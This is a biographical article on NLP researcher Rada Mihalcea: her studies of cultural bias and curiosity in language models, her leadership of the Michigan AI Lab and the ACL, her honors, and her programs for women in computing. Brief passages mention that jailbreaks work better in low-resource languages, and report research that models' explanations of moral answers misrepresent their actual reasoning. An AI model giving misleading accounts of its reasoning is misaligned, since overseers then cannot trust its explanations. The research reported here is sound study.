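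Mihalcea and colleagues concede in a footnote that the gaps in AI do not exactly match the acronym's five terms, and they use the word partly in its ordinary sense. Cost is a more serious objection. They admit that small communities look less profitable, that governments which spend on them may fall behind rivals, and that charities have other urgent needs. They reply that companies may underestimate these markets and that public and charitable money can cover part of the shortfall. They also cite research in which even small amounts of diverse data improved a model. This is probably their best answer, since needing less data would make the work cheaper, but they do not estimate the cost, so it is hard to know how fully it meets the objection.

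There is also a risk of replacing a Western default with stereotypes of everyone else. The paper notes that people often belong to more than one culture, and they may not behave as outsiders expect. Her next study of culture produced some evidence on this.

### Comparing people's questions with a model's

In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) studied the questions that language models write, whereas most tests of cultural knowledge look at their answers. They collected questions on 16 topics that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers. They told six language models to imagine being from each country and to write questions on the same topics. They compared the two sets on four features of style: how ambiguous a question is, how open-ended it is, whether it uses rhetorical devices, and how well it connects ideas.

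People's questions varied between countries more than two and a half times as much as the models' did (a standard deviation of 0.0785 against 0.029). The models came closest to people in Western countries and were furthest from people in East Asia. The smallest model, LLaMA-3-8b, matched people best, with an average distance of 0.25, and GPT-5 matched them least, at 0.42.

The models were also poor at predicting which topics interest people in each country. The study measured this with a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed ones. LLaMA-3-8b scored 0.17, and the other five models scored below zero, down to −0.29 for GPT-4o. Models tended to rank family and entertainment near the top, while people asked more about the arts, beauty and business.

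The model's guesses were most accurate where people fit a stereotype. People in Argentina and Brazil did ask a lot about family and entertainment. In Britain, people asked more about the arts than about politics, and the model's ranking matched poorly. People also did not consistently follow the patterns that theories of culture predict, so those theories would be an unreliable guide for adapting a model to a country.

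Some of the gap between people and models probably comes from the test. The team told each model to write from its "cultural context", but nobody had asked Yahoo's users to represent their countries. For France, one model wrote a question about the role of public holidays in French society, which a visitor might ask. Yahoo's users were also not a cross-section of any country, and the team machine-translated their questions into English.

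Borah and colleagues then tried to make LLaMA-3-8b more curious by training it further on questions from Brazil, Britain and the Philippines. This narrowed the gap between the model and people by up to half. The best version responded to 75% of test statements with a question, while the original model never did, even when instructed to be curious.

They also checked whether asking questions helps a model understand other cultures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three existing tests.

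| Test | Answers at once | Asks and answers its own questions first | Same, with questions from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (is this behavior acceptable?) | 70.5 | 72.1 | 71.1 |
| CulturalBench (cultural knowledge) | 64.7 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Cultural Commonsense (local customs) | 48.5 | 49.6 | 56.2 |

Asking questions helped every time, but most of the gains were small. Some of the improvement may come from working through a problem before answering, which can help a model even if it asks no questions. The gain of almost eight points on local customs is the best evidence that the training itself helped.

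### Her views on AI

Mihalcea gave a keynote on culture in NLP at the 2025 conference of NAACL, the ACL's chapter for the Americas. On the social network Bluesky, Mihalcea (2025) described her subject as "learning from many cultures as a key to the success of NLP", which she said would bring more innovation and impact as well as better systems. She called the talk a reflection of her "life-long passion for cultures and languages". That November she gave a joint keynote with Joan Nwatu, one of her co-authors on the WEIRD paper, at a workshop on socially responsible and trustworthy AI models, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote — Rada Mihalcea & Joan Nwatu* (2025).

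Her main concern about bias is who benefits from AI. The WEIRD paper warns that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor and change how people see themselves and others. It also connects bias with security, because attempts to bypass a model's safety rules work especially well in languages with little training data. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), another of her projects, exposes weaknesses in how language models handle socially harmful requests, in ordinary use and under attack.

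She has also studied whether people can trust a model's account of its own reasoning. According to an abstract on her page in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive of papers (*Rada Mihalcea*), models mostly reason from duties while working out answers to moral questions, but put more weight on consequences when they explain those answers afterward. A plausible explanation may therefore be a poor record of how the model reached its decision.

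The WEIRD paper links a "crisis in data transparency" to fast research under "minimal or non-existent regulations and standards". It recommends that researchers work with policymakers and lawyers on data licenses and clear records of where data comes from. It also recommends that governments give companies incentives to serve poorer communities.

The paper sets a demanding standard for "NLP for social good", language technology aimed at problems such as health, education and poverty. It describes an imaginary health app in rural Nigeria that mistakes heat rashes for serious illness because its developers never consulted local doctors or patients. Mihalcea and colleagues want developers to learn what a community needs before they start, and they commend efforts to help researchers recognize when not to build a system.

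## Directing the Michigan AI Lab and leading the ACL, 2017 to 2026

Mihalcea became director of the Michigan AI Lab in 2017, four years after she joined the university. The lab opened in 1988 under Ramesh Jain. At a recent count it had about 25 faculty and research staff and nearly 100 PhD students. They work on most areas of AI, including machine learning, computer vision, speech and robotics, so its scope is much broader than that of her own LIT Lab.

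In an interview with the University of Michigan, Mihalcea said the lab's main goal was to improve the basic technologies of AI. The lab also does applied research, but she does not want it to depend on present methods, which "could become obsolete in a few years". She added that large language models are only part of the field. Money is probably another good reason for this policy, because companies can spend far more on computing and a university lab that tried to compete with them on the largest models would almost certainly lose.

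Much of the director's job seems to be bringing people together. The University of Michigan's *Rada Mihalcea elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2026) credits her with starting an annual AI Symposium and NLP Day, a partners program for companies and a community outreach program. The Michigan AI Laboratory's website also lists a summer camp, tutorials on generative AI and Friday Night AI events. According to the university, the lab has grown significantly under her, but the announcement has no 2017 figure to compare with the present one. AI has also expanded almost everywhere since then, so it is hard to know how much of the lab's growth is due to her.

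She also co-directs the e-Health and Artificial Intelligence Initiative (e-HAIL), which helps engineers form teams with researchers at Michigan Medicine, the university's medical center. Its projects include a chatbot for questions about reproductive health and an effort to improve the diagnosis of dizziness. Mihalcea wants teams to include subject experts from the start, which the developers of the imaginary Nigerian health app in her WEIRD paper failed to do.

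She still held both posts in spring 2026.

### The Jenkins chair

Mihalcea, a full professor since 2015, became the Janice M. Jenkins Collegiate Professor of Computer Science and Engineering on March 1, 2020. A collegiate professorship is an additional title for a professor, and it honors a former faculty member. The Regents, the university's governing board, created this one in February 2020, along with at least three others in engineering. The College of Engineering pays for it. Each appointment lasts up to five years and is renewable, according to the University of Michigan's *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2020). Her first term ran until February 28, 2025. She still had the title in 2026, so the university must have renewed her appointment.

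Janice Jenkins (1932–2023) was the first woman on the faculty of Michigan's electrical and computer engineering department, which hired her in 1980. She had raised five children and started college at 37, the same year as her oldest child. She earned her PhD at 46 and came to Michigan at 48. In *Janice Jenkins, Ph.D*, a profile from the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering, she recalled worrying more about her age than about discrimination against women. "I didn't tell anyone how old I was," she said. She stayed for 22 years and became known as a mentor of young engineers. She researched the automated analysis of heart rhythms, according to Wikipedia's *Janice Jenkins*.

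Jenkins worked in a different field from Mihalcea, but the chair's name suits her, as she has spent much of her time at Michigan trying to bring more women into computing.

### Four years of ACL office

By the time she took the chair, Mihalcea was partway through a series of offices at the ACL. The society's secretary, Shiqi Zhao, had announced her election as vice-president-elect for a term starting on January 1, 2019. The winner normally goes on to three more offices, each for a year. Under the ACL's *Updated Constitution*, the executive committee must confirm the moves to vice president and president, but members do not vote again.

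| Year | Mihalcea's office | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Vice-president-elect | Sits on the executive committee |
| 2020 | Vice president | Starts work on the annual meeting two years ahead |
| 2021 | President | Chairs the executive committee and the members' business meeting |
| 2022 | Past president | Stays on the executive committee and joins the nominating committee |

Mihalcea was elected only once for the ACL vice presidency and presidency, and she became vice president in 2020. Some biographies instead mention an election as vice president in 2018 and another as president in 2021.

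The president draws up the executive committee's agenda with the secretary and makes sure the committee's decisions are carried out, according to the ACL's *Officer Duties*. The president also gives the after-dinner speech at the conference banquet, though Mihalcea's conference took place online. The vice president's work on a future meeting continues after the year in that office ends. The ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) list Mihalcea as reporting on preparations for the 2022 meeting, planned for Dublin.

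In July of her year as past president, she also began a three-year term on the council of the Computing Community Consortium. The consortium develops ideas for computing research and presents them to policymakers and industry, according to the University of Michigan's *Rada Mihalcea named new council member for CRA Computing Community Consortium*.

### "Stop chasing accuracy numbers"

In her presidential address at the ACL's annual meeting in August 2021, Mihalcea told researchers to "stop chasing accuracy numbers" and said that NLP is about more than record scores. She argued that neural networks had taken over much of NLP, although they are hard to explain, pick up biases and use a great deal of energy. The field's standard tests measured none of these problems. One of her doctoral students wrote an account of the speech, *From ACL 2021 with love* (2021), for Meedan, a non-profit that works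 on fact-checking.

Her lie-detection research is an example of the problem, because the high scores on courtroom clips did not carry over to other situations. She still uses accuracy as a measure, including on three tests in her 2025 study of curiosity, and without such a score it would be hard to show that a model had improved. Her advice makes most sense as a warning against treating one number as the whole result.

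The conference's special theme that year was NLP for social good. Mihalcea helped lead an informal discussion of it with Zhijing Jin and Sam Bowman, two other NLP researchers. The group settled on a loose definition of "social good", on the condition that researchers do not exaggerate what their work achieves. A loose definition can include subjects as different as climate change and the preservation of indigenous languages. It also makes the label easy for almost anyone to claim, which is presumably why the participants added the condition.

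The ACL made other changes during her presidency, but the sources do not credit them to her personally. It set up an Ethics Committee to advise on what counts as ethical research, with three co-chairs serving until the end of 2026. It also introduced ACL Rolling Review, a central system where authors submit a paper for review before committing it to a particular conference, with monthly deadlines starting on May 15, 2021. The society was growing quickly and expected to end the year with more than 7,000 members, according to the ACL's *Newsletter 2021* (2021).

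### Mentoring all year round

Many of the new members were students, and conferences could not offer them enough advice. Before the 2019 meeting, the organizers asked 2,901 registered participants whether they wanted to join a mentoring program. Within three days they had 260 replies, in which 179 people asked for a mentor and 42 offered to be one, according to the ACL's *2019Q3 Reports* (2019). Students who could not attend the meeting had no access to the mentoring sessions.

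Mihalcea writes on her website that "we started the ACL Year Round Mentorship program." She is one of its seven current organizers, who include Jin and Oana Ignat, a co-author of the WEIRD paper. The program holds free online meetings at times that suit different parts of the world. Mentors discuss questions such as how to choose a research topic and whether to do a PhD. One mentor can talk to many students at once, so the shortage of mentors matters less, but each student gets less individual attention.

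The ACL counts more than 2,500 members and more than 100 speakers in the program, so many students wanted this kind of advice. Finding out whether it helped them would require following their careers and comparing those with the careers of similar students who did not join.

### How the ACL chooses its fellows

A fellowship is a permanent honor that a scholarly society gives to a few of its members. The ACL chose eight new fellows in 2021, about one for every 900 members. Other people nominate candidates, and a nominating committee of nine evaluates them. Six are existing fellows, and the other three are the most recent past presidents, who each serve for three years and chair the committee in their final year.

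The ACL requires the committee to have at least three men, three women and two members from each of three world regions. Members may not nominate or recommend anyone while serving. They also take no part in judging close relatives, colleagues at the same institution or people they have worked with in the past five years.

These rules have not guaranteed a balanced list of fellows. Mihalcea's executive committee discussed the imbalance in July 2021, according to the ACL's *2021Q3 Minutes* (2021). The committee asked for figures on the gender of ACL members and wanted the nominating committee to work with regional chapters to find more candidates. Seeking more candidates was a reasonable start, because a committee can only choose from the names it receives.

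Under the same rules, Mihalcea would have served on the nominating committee from 2022 to 2024, chairing it in the last year. She became an ACL fellow in 2025.

### Three fellowships, three citations

She was already a fellow of two larger societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers all of computing, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Both publish a short citation with each fellowship.

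| Year | Society | Work in the citation |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ACM | NLP, especially data-driven and graph-based methods |
| 2021 | AAAI | NLP and computational social science |
| 2025 | ACL | Graph-based methods, computational social science and NLP for social good |

The citations roughly follow the order of her career. The first is mainly about methods, such as TextRank. The second adds her research on people, and the third adds the use of language technology for social problems. But graph-based methods appear again in the third, 21 years after TextRank, so her later interests have not replaced her early work in the citations. Word sense disambiguation, the subject of her PECASE citation, does not appear in any of the three.

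A university can also explain a fellowship differently from the society that awarded it. The University of Michigan's *CoE's Rada Mihalcea named Fellow of the ACM* (2019) linked her ACM fellowship to her work on human interaction and mentioned deception, emotion and humor. None of these is in the ACM's citation. The announcement also describes ACM fellows as the top 1% of the society's members.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected her as a member in 2026. The Academy, founded in 1780, elects artists, journalists and people in public policy as well as computer scientists. She was one of three Michigan faculty members elected that year and the first from the university's computer science division. She said she shared the recognition with her students and collaborators.

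### Women in computing

Two of her main honors at Michigan are for her work on behalf of women and other underrepresented groups. She received the Carol Hollenshead Award, for promoting equity and social change, in 2018, and the Sarah Goddard Power Award, which honors people who have improved the position of women through their leadership, scholarship or other professional work, in 2019. Emily Provost, a colleague in computer science, told The University Record that many people recognize how few women there are in the field, but Mihalcea stands out for "her drive to act".

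Her best-known program is Girls Encoded, which encourages girls and women to study computer science and supports those who already do. She also started Discover CS, an introductory course for students with little programming experience, and a seminar series on women in computing. Her other outreach programs include Explore CS Research and AI Explorers, and she has arranged for undergraduates to do research with a mentor. She wrote FunPython, a tutorial on the enjoyable side of programming, for children aged 10 to 15.

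The university's announcements describe these programs but don't include enrollment figures or results. The awards are evidence that colleagues value her efforts, but they don't show how many students those efforts kept in computing.

WXYZ Detroit's *Meet the woman doing groundbreaking AI research at U-M* (2024) cites a 2020 World Economic Forum report in which women held 26% of data and AI jobs while making up about 47% of the US workforce. Mihalcea told the station that women do not lack interest. She said that many of the first people to work in computing were women and that men came to dominate it later. She sees the same thing happening in AI: "a lot of people want in, and some people are pushed out."

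The 26% figure alone cannot confirm this explanation, because it would be the same whether women left the field or never entered it. Her mostly female Math Olympiad team supports part of her argument, and she thinks more women do research in Romania than elsewhere. If she is right, the shortage depends on the society and is not inevitable. Her programs address both possible causes, since Discover CS makes the field easier to enter and Girls Encoded tries to keep women in it.

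She received the 2022 Distinguished Faculty Achievement Award, her third major Michigan honor, which is for senior faculty with an outstanding record in research, teaching, mentoring and service. By then, according to the University of Michigan, she had also received two awards for papers with lasting impact, one from AAAI and one from an ACM conference on multimodal interaction.

### An award for Cluj

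Romania began to honor Mihalcea soon after she received the PECASE. The Romanian Academy gave her its award for science and technology in 2010, one of two it gives each year. Cluj-Napoca made her an honorary citizen in 2013, and the Aspen Institute's Romanian branch gave her its innovation and technology award in 2014.

She wanted younger researchers in Romania to have the kind of early recognition she had received in the United States. "I realized there is no such thing in Romania," she said of the PECASE on the Immigrant Computer Scientists Podcast in 2022. "So I started one myself, working with the city of Cluj." The award had been running for eight years by then, so it began around 2014, shortly after she became an honorary citizen. The podcast's notes call it the Romanian equivalent of the PECASE, though the PECASE is given by the national government and she started hers with a city.

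Mihalcea believes she can do more for Romanian research from Michigan than she could in Romania. If she went back, she said, "I wouldn't have the power to contribute back."
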